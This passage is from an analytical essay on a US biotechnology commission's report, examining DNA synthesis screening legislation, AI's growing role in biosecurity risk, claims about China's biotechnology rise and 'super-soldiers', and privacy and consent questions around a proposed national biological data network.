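1. identify concerns before choosing the tools to deal with them;
2. assess risks with people from many sectors, without letting one sector dominate;
3. cover research from start to finish whoever pays for it, including cloud laboratories and AI-assisted design;
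4. create new regulatory tools when the existing ones fail;
5. test those tools before using them widely;
6. make sure that solutions are actually in use;
7. revise its rules regularly, as programmers issue new versions of software.

The third requirement fills two of the gaps in section 4.4. The second requirement fits awkwardly with the commissioners' choice of Commerce, and Evans leaves the body's location to political negotiation. He also estimates that such a body would have introduced DNA screening within 18 months instead of two decades. That seems optimistic, because Congress would have to create the body first, and much of the delay since 2025 has been in Congress.

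Even a well-designed biotechnology regulator might not have the right powers. The models that the 2024 groups most wanted to test include general-purpose chatbots, made by companies that don't handle biological material. Hopkins and colleagues had already warned that no agency clearly had the authority to audit these models or act on the results. A mandate to test "advanced tools" in biotechnology would not obviously provide that authority. The commissioners could have asked Congress to resolve this without specifying any technical tests. Developing safeguards need not have cost much either. NTI asked for at least $8 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST office, to develop them for AI in biology. The minimum over five years would be $40 million, less than 0.3 percent of the commission's total.

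### How the report's emphasis has held up

AI has advanced quickly since the commissioners finished their research. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), a guide for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, reports that AI models now outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting laboratory work, linking to an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Such tests measure the quality of advice rather than laboratory results. Someone who wanted to misuse the advice would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, but expert help with failed experiments is no longer scarce.

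Leaders of the AI industry have acknowledged the problem. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory DNA screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers. Writing to the White House science office later that month, Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted their warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode." Recommending regulation of a different industry is convenient for AI companies, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, and the AI executives' warning reflects badly on their own products.

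The letter supports the commissioners' decision to give screening priority. If AI spreads knowledge more widely, it makes sense to guard the point where people turn it into physical material. But researchers no longer treat screening as enough. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), divides prevention into four parts: general-purpose AI models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA screening and laboratory regulation. Section 4.4 of the commission's report is strong on the fourth part but has almost nothing on the other three.

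The commissioners' more hopeful view of AI has some merit. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI's contribution to solving biosecurity problems deserves at least as much attention as the threat. The commissioners' plan to use machine learning on unfamiliar sequences is a good example of such a contribution. Still, defensive uses of AI don't remove the need to know what a new model can do before its developer releases it. The commissioners were right about fragmented oversight and screening, but they gave the dangers of AI models too little attention even by the standards of 2024, and the omission looks worse now.

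### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, neither of whom sat on the commission, made the main attempt to put section 4.4 into law. They introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 January. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) of FAS wrote in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the commission's recommendation had partly inspired the bill.

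Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to verify their customers and check orders against a government list of worrying sequences. They would also have to report possible matches, without exposing private information, to a system that could detect a customer splitting a suspicious order among several companies. Auditors would test sellers at random with simulated attacks. Companies that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 and individuals up to $500,000. To limit the burden, the bill would let sellers offer universities with good records a faster review and would have Commerce exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

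The bill also addresses the commissioners' wider complaints. NIST would set up a "sandbox", a controlled setting where officials and outside experts could test safety tools and new forms of oversight. The White House science office would have 90 days to review all federal biosecurity powers and plan how to make oversight more effective. It would then advise Congress on whether to combine some of those powers in a new body. The senators have therefore postponed the commissioners' largest proposal, and call screening a "stopgap".

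The bill does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but AI groups have supported it for its effect on AI risk. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, Rocco announced that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy organisation, had endorsed it, and cited the concern that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain. The bill would help only if screening keeps up. A program that looks for similarities to known hazards may miss a sequence that an AI tool has designed to work in the same way but look different. The bill would have NIST study models that predict what a sequence does, which could help screeners catch such sequences, but it would not require anyone to test the AI tools themselves.

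While the bill was pending, the White House issued a DNA screening policy for federally funded researchers on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy. Grantees will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must check every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that NIST has verified. Laboratory DNA printers must block any job that a verified screening program has not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could revise it.

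Only Congress can close that gap, and it has moved slowly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds unusual agreement between the parties and support from industry, but the obstacles it lists include congressional gridlock and the risk that companies will capture their regulator. The House has passed a narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). A broader House bill on the security of DNA synthesis was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). Neither that bill nor the Senate's had become law by 12 November, when NTI's staff urged the sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January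 2027. NTI's staff also want the combined law to have NIST test screening software against sequences designed by AI.

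## Is the report's view of China justified, and does its programme threaten civil liberties?

Competition with China colours the commissioners' view of safety, and it is their main reason for wanting to restrict trade, investment and data. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China is overtaking the United States in biotechnology.
2. China will use its hold on supply chains as a weapon.
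3. China is developing biotechnology for its armed forces.
4. So the United States must slow China down as well as speed itself up.

There is good evidence that China is catching up and that Americans depend on it for some medicines. The public evidence about the Chinese military is much weaker. Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need more support.

### Is China overtaking the United States?

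The commission's interim report of December 2023 still put the United States ahead of China, as do parts of the final report. Young was more precise, telling Breaking Defense that China had already passed the United States in some areas of biology and would pass it in others if current trends continued.

Several of the report's figures support Young's version. NSCEB says that companies based in China started 3 percent of clinical trials in 2013 and 28 percent in 2023. China's share of world pharmaceutical output rose from 5 percent in 2002 to nearly 25 percent in 2019. Both figures come from a 2024 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In synthetic biology, which redesigns organisms, Chinese researchers wrote 13 percent of the most highly cited papers in 2010 and 60 percent in 2023, while the American share fell from 45 percent to 7 percent.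 Citations are an imperfect measure because scientists tend to cite colleagues in their own country and China has many scientists, but that hardly explains so large a change.

The report's most dramatic figure, a 400-fold rise in Chinese spending on drug research in a decade, is also the hardest to believe. The commissioners cite an article on the trade news site Labiotech and give neither the starting nor the final amount. Spending would have had to grow by an average of 82 percent a year. If China now spent $20 billion a year, it would have spent only $50 million a decade ago, although the commissioners themselves say Beijing had named biotechnology a strategic industry in 2011 and backed it with subsidies. A 400 percent (fivefold) increase would be far more plausible, and someone may have confused the two.

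Other figures are weaker evidence of a Chinese lead in biotechnology than they seem. China's 22 percent share of international patent applications in 2019 covers all technologies, not just biotechnology, and the figure for 100-fold growth in the market value of Chinese biotechnology firms only runs to 2021. The commissioners also say that the United States has more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel Prize winners than any other country. China's rapid progress is a serious finding, but it does not show that China leads overall.

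### Could China cut off American medicines?

The best-known supply figure, 79 percent, comes from BIO's 2024 survey. NSCEB's executive summary gives it as the share of companies that depend on Chinese firms "for at least some component of their manufacturing," so a company that bought a single ingredient from a single Chinese supplier would count. About twenty pages later, the report uses the same survey to support a claim that the American industry is "utterly reliant" on one firm, WuXi AppTec.

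BIO wanted Congress to go slowly, whereas the commissioners use its number to argue for a ban, though one that would give companies time to wind down long contracts. An endnote cites a Fierce Pharma article on the survey, whose headline gave BIO's warning to lawmakers that a sudden break with Chinese manufacturers could harm millions of patients.

The figures for common medicines are harder to reconcile. In a list of possible catastrophes, the commissioners write that the United States imports "up to 90%" of its most commonly used medicine from China, naming ibuprofen, hydrocortisone and acetaminophen, but they give no source. Elsewhere they put China's share of American acetaminophen at 70 percent and its share of imported active ingredients at up to 28 percent each year from 2014 to 2022. "Up to 90%" may be true of some individual drug, but the report offers no support for it as a description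 of common medicines in general. Import shares can understate dependence on China, however, because a tablet made in India from Chinese ingredients may count as an Indian import.

Dependence on China is dangerous only if Beijing would exploit it, and the commissioners have a precedent for thinking it would. In late 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. But it did so during an escalating trade dispute, after Washington had restricted sales of advanced chip technology to China. The episode suggests that Beijing will withhold supplies as leverage, and that it may do so in response to the kind of restriction the commissioners recommend.

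China also relies on the United States for pharmaceuticals, so it too has something to lose. The commissioners took one chart from an Atlantic Council article called "The US Is Relying More on China for Pharmaceuticals — and Vice Versa", but their heading for it, "The U.S. Relies Heavily on Chinese Pharmaceuticals", omits China's reliance. They concede that biotechnology alone cannot secure the country's medicines, and that bringing generic drug production home will take separate legislation. Congress could therefore fund their whole programme and the country could still face much of the shortage they describe.

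### The dispute over "super-soldiers"

NSCEB warns that drone warfare "will seem quaint" beside "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers with fused human and artificial intelligence." The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military. The most detailed attack on this passage is Klarenberg's *The Pentagon Is Using a Fabricated Chinese Threat*, which appeared in MintPress News, a website hostile to American foreign policy, and was republished by ScheerPost. Klarenberg checked the commission's sources and found little about soldiers in them.

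The commissioners write, for example, that the Chinese Communist Party "has long called for 'population improvement'". One of their sources is a 2003 news item that, according to Klarenberg, concerns a member of a purely advisory body who wanted better health care for baby girls. Another is an essay from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science on editing human embryos, eggs and sperm. Klarenberg reports that the essay describes Chinese experiments aimed only at preventing disease, mentions comparable British and American work, and contains nothing about military use. The commissioners also claim that experts see a willingness to pursue eugenics, citing an Associated Press article on birth control, abortion and sterilisation among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The article is evidence of a grave abuse, but it doesn't show that China is trying to breed better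 troops.

An earlier American accusation was no better documented. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, wrote that China had tested people in its army in the hope of enhancing soldiers' abilities. Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering 'Super Soldiers'?* notes that he offered no evidence. According to Futurism's *Genetic Enhancements*, neither Ratcliffe nor the CIA answered NBC's request for details. The article adds that the US military has done plenty of its own research on enhancing soldiers, though apparently without gene editing.

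There is better evidence that Chinese strategists are interested in the subject. Wortzel (2022), in *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology*, a paper on the website of West Point's Modern War Institute, translates Chinese phrases about biology as an emerging form of strategic power and about genetic weapons aimed at particular races. The phrases about genetic weapons don't show whether the writers proposed such weapons or feared them. Another phrase in the paper's glossary describes the United States as trying to seize the commanding heights of military competition in biology. The commissioners say the same about China.

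Others see an active Chinese effort. In *Pathogen Policy*, an article for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Sobolik writes that the Chinese military is working with biomedical laboratories throughout the country. Strider Technologies, which sells intelligence of this kind, says in *Strider Report Identifies More Than 800 Chinese Biotech Firms* (2026) that all these firms have links to China's military or security services. A link could be anything from a shared research grant to a weapons contract.

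Klarenberg is right that the sources are weak, but "fabricated" is too strong. He cites a British defence ministry paper on implants and gene editing for soldiers as proof of Western intentions. If Western planners take such ideas seriously, Chinese planners could plausibly do so too. He also quotes a researcher, Jeff Kaye, who believes Washington is spreading a false fear to fund enhanced soldiers of its own. None of the report's ten defence recommendations funds such work. The largest pays for factories to make products such as jet fuel, ship coatings and textiles for uniforms.

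Rozo responded to doubters by telling Breaking Defense, "This isn't science fiction". She went on to describe AI designing new molecules and computer models testing them, but offered no new evidence about soldiers. The commissioners list brain-computer interfaces among the "far-future capabilities" that are not their primary focus, yet their most frightening passage relies on that technology. The classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

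The report is more convincing where it is more sober. In the defence chapter, NSCEB cites the State Department's assessment that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, whereas China is doing dual-use research that "may" break the treaty banning such weapons. The commissioners also describe how Chinese authorities collected genomic data on millions of people in Xinjiang to identify Uyghurs. This is their best-documented example of a government using biotechnology against people, and it involves existing laboratory techniques.

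### Does it follow that America should slow China down?

BioCentury traced the commission's zero-sum view of biotechnology to its belief that China is turning science into a weapon. But in the commissioners' own opening story, American patients benefit enormously from a Chinese discovery. Researchers in Shanghai invent a drug that effectively ends cancer, and Americans use it for years before Beijing withholds it during a crisis over Taiwan. Slowing the Shanghai laboratory might prevent both the blackmail and the cure. A second factory in a friendly country, or a licence to make the drug in the United States, would deal with the threat and keep the benefit.

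The commissioners also give reasons to doubt that slowing China would work. Their model is the controls that Washington placed on advanced chips from 2022. Those controls could plausibly work because a few allied countries make the specialised equipment needed to produce the chips. In biotechnology, NSCEB explains, much of the value lies in people, data, patents and know-how, which are difficult to stop at a border. Controls on equipment would probably delay China less than they did for chips. The commissioners sensibly conclude that export controls should be narrow and temporary, but the promise to "slow China down" then depends mainly on limits to investment, suppliers and data.

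The commission takes a harder tone on research: "China does not have a right to American research—period." It allows for work with China on biosafety and biosecurity standards "where prudent", for the sound reason that better standards could reduce biological threats "regardless of their origin." But it attaches no separate recommendation or budget to this work, and the $50 million it sets aside for international norms belongs to the chapter on allies and partners. It also accuses China of withholding information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic. If that is true, cooperation will be difficult, but it is also a reason to want rules that China has agreed to.

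### How the restrictions became law

The BIOSECURE Act is the clearest success of the commission's second track. Rozo and other commissioners endorsed it in 2024, when it targeted WuXi AppTec, its sister company WuXi Biologics and other contractors. According to BioCentury, nobody had reintroduced it in the new Congress when the report appeared. The commission proposed a version for companies that work with the Defense, Energy or health departments or with the intelligence agencies. It would cover suppliers on two existing government blacklists and any others the president designated. A BIOSECURE Act became law with the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, but the commission can claim only part of the credit because the idea is older than the report.

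The commissioners state as a fact that WuXi AppTec, the act's best-known target, "has transferred American IP [intellectual property] to the Chinese government". They cite a Reuters report that American intelligence officials had told senators the company shared a client's data with Beijing. That is an allegation, and the public cannot examine the evidence for it.

The Treasury has proposed stricter investment rules than the commissioners first recommended. The commissioners complained that about a fifth of transactions involving American investment in China have no reported value, and wanted investors to notify the government of their biotechnology deals there. After a year, the Treasury would report its findings, and Congress could then consider screening or bans. On 22 October 2026, the Treasury instead proposed a rule that already included prohibitions, as the law firm Wiley explains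 in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The rule would implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act of 2025. In August, a Republican and a Democratic senator had introduced a separate bill on biotechnology investment, which Bergeson describes in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent "Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China"* (2026).

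John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the Treasury's proposal a victory for the American people in the committee's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026). *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reported that Western drug companies have put tens of billions of dollars into Chinese firms to find new products. The Treasury seems to have taken this into account. Its proposal exempts licensing deals, in which a company buys the rights to a drug without investing in its inventor (Liu, 2026, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*). American companies could therefore keep licensing Chinese drugs, which a strictly zero-sum policy would not allow.

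A week later, a columnist for the Chinese state newspaper China Daily accused Washington of what the commissioners had accused China of. The column, *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026), is a reply to American policy in general rather than to the commission.

### Who would control the biological data?

The Web of Biological Data would link collections that now use different formats. A national laboratory would run it for the Department of Energy, starting with federally funded data and eventually connecting as many sources as possible. Much of the data would come from plants, animals and microbes, but NSCEB's diagram also includes human genomes and health records.

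The commissioners want the Web to have access controls from the start, apply stricter rules to human data than to plant data, and comply with privacy law. They also want the Department of Homeland Security to treat genetic data as critical infrastructure, and Congress to check that existing rules keep sensitive data out of Chinese hands. But these measures mostly target hackers and foreign governments. Section 4.1, which describes the Web, has no rule on whether people must consent to having their data pooled, or on whether American police or intelligence agencies could search it. The Web's managers would decide much of the access policy case by case.

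Pooling also creates a risk that the commissioners describe without drawing out its consequences. They suggest that human data unrelated to health, such as a person's location, could be more open to the public unless someone uses it to identify individuals. But they note in the next section that data about gut microbes also once seemed harmless, until large-scale analysis showed that it could identify people. The Web is meant to make datasets easier to combine, and identifying a person often depends on combining them. If one file contains a volunteer's genome without her name and another lists her age, town and clinic visits, neither may identify her alone, but together they might.

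The harshest critics barely discuss this problem. Kyrylenko, writing in The New American, describes the Web mainly as a way of keeping sensitive data under domestic control. Klarenberg quotes a line about biotechnology's "transformative" effect on surveillance. The line sounds ominous on its own, but the next sentence of the report is about sensors that detect germs and chemicals on the battlefield.

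The comparison with China is only partly fair. The commissioners want the United States to treat biological data as a strategic resource, as China does. But by their account, Chinese law may require companies to hand over all human genetic material and data from clinical trials, while the Web would start with research that taxpayers already fund. Congress could widen this difference by writing a consent requirement and a ban on law enforcement searches into the statute that creates the Web.

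### Consent and the enhancement of soldiers

The commissioners say that Congress "must" direct the Department of Defense to define principles for the ethical use of biotechnology. They want the department to consult industry, universities, civil society and local communities, and to consider how biotechnology might affect the environment. For treatments that improve troops' performance, they want it to address informed consent, whether a treatment can be reversed, and whether its effects would pass to a soldier's children. The precedent is a set of five principles for military AI that came out of a strategy from the first Trump administration.

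Klarenberg objects that the whole proposal is about 250 words long and defines neither ethics nor the "American values" it invokes. He makes a better point by citing a 2021 paper in which the British defence ministry warned that soldiers may find it hard to consent freely because they are used to following orders. The ministry also asked whether someone who refused an enhancement would be disobeying a lawful command.

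The Air Force Research Laboratory is already studying gut bacteria, NSCEB reports, in the hope of developing probiotics that make service members more alert. Few people would object to a probiotic they could stop taking, but more would object to an implant, and a heritable change would affect people who had never enlisted. The commissioners raise the right questions but set no limits. They do not ask Congress to prohibit heritable treatments or guarantee a right to refuse enhancement, and they leave the department that would benefit from enhancement to write the principles.

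An outside body could help, but none of the 49 recommendations would create a standing ethics commission. In a report that the commission paid for, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine came somewhat closer by proposing a research network with a programme on ethical and social questions, which could inform the rules but not enforce them.

### Does the commission's membership matter?

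Kyrylenko and Klarenberg, writing from opposite ends of the political spectrum, both criticise the commission's members for their ties to the CIA and the Pentagon. Rozo's employer, In-Q-Tel, has close ties to the CIA, Dawn Meyerriecks led the CIA's science and technology directorate, and Dov Zakheim is a former Pentagon official. Kyrylenko calls such people the "Deep State", and Klarenberg says most of the commissioners are not neutral experts.

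The commissioners' careers do not make the claims about China false, and their defence backgrounds are unsurprising, since Congress let the leaders of its armed services committees choose most of the members. Those backgrounds probably influenced which questions the commissioners asked. They examined in detail how China might obtain American genetic data, but paid much less attention to how Washington might use it. None of the seven members from outside Congress is known mainly for work on privacy or medical ethics. Rozo's position also raises a more ordinary concern than the one about spies, since In-Q-Tel has invested heavily in biotechnology, according to Klarenberg, and the report recommends public spending that could help the same industry.
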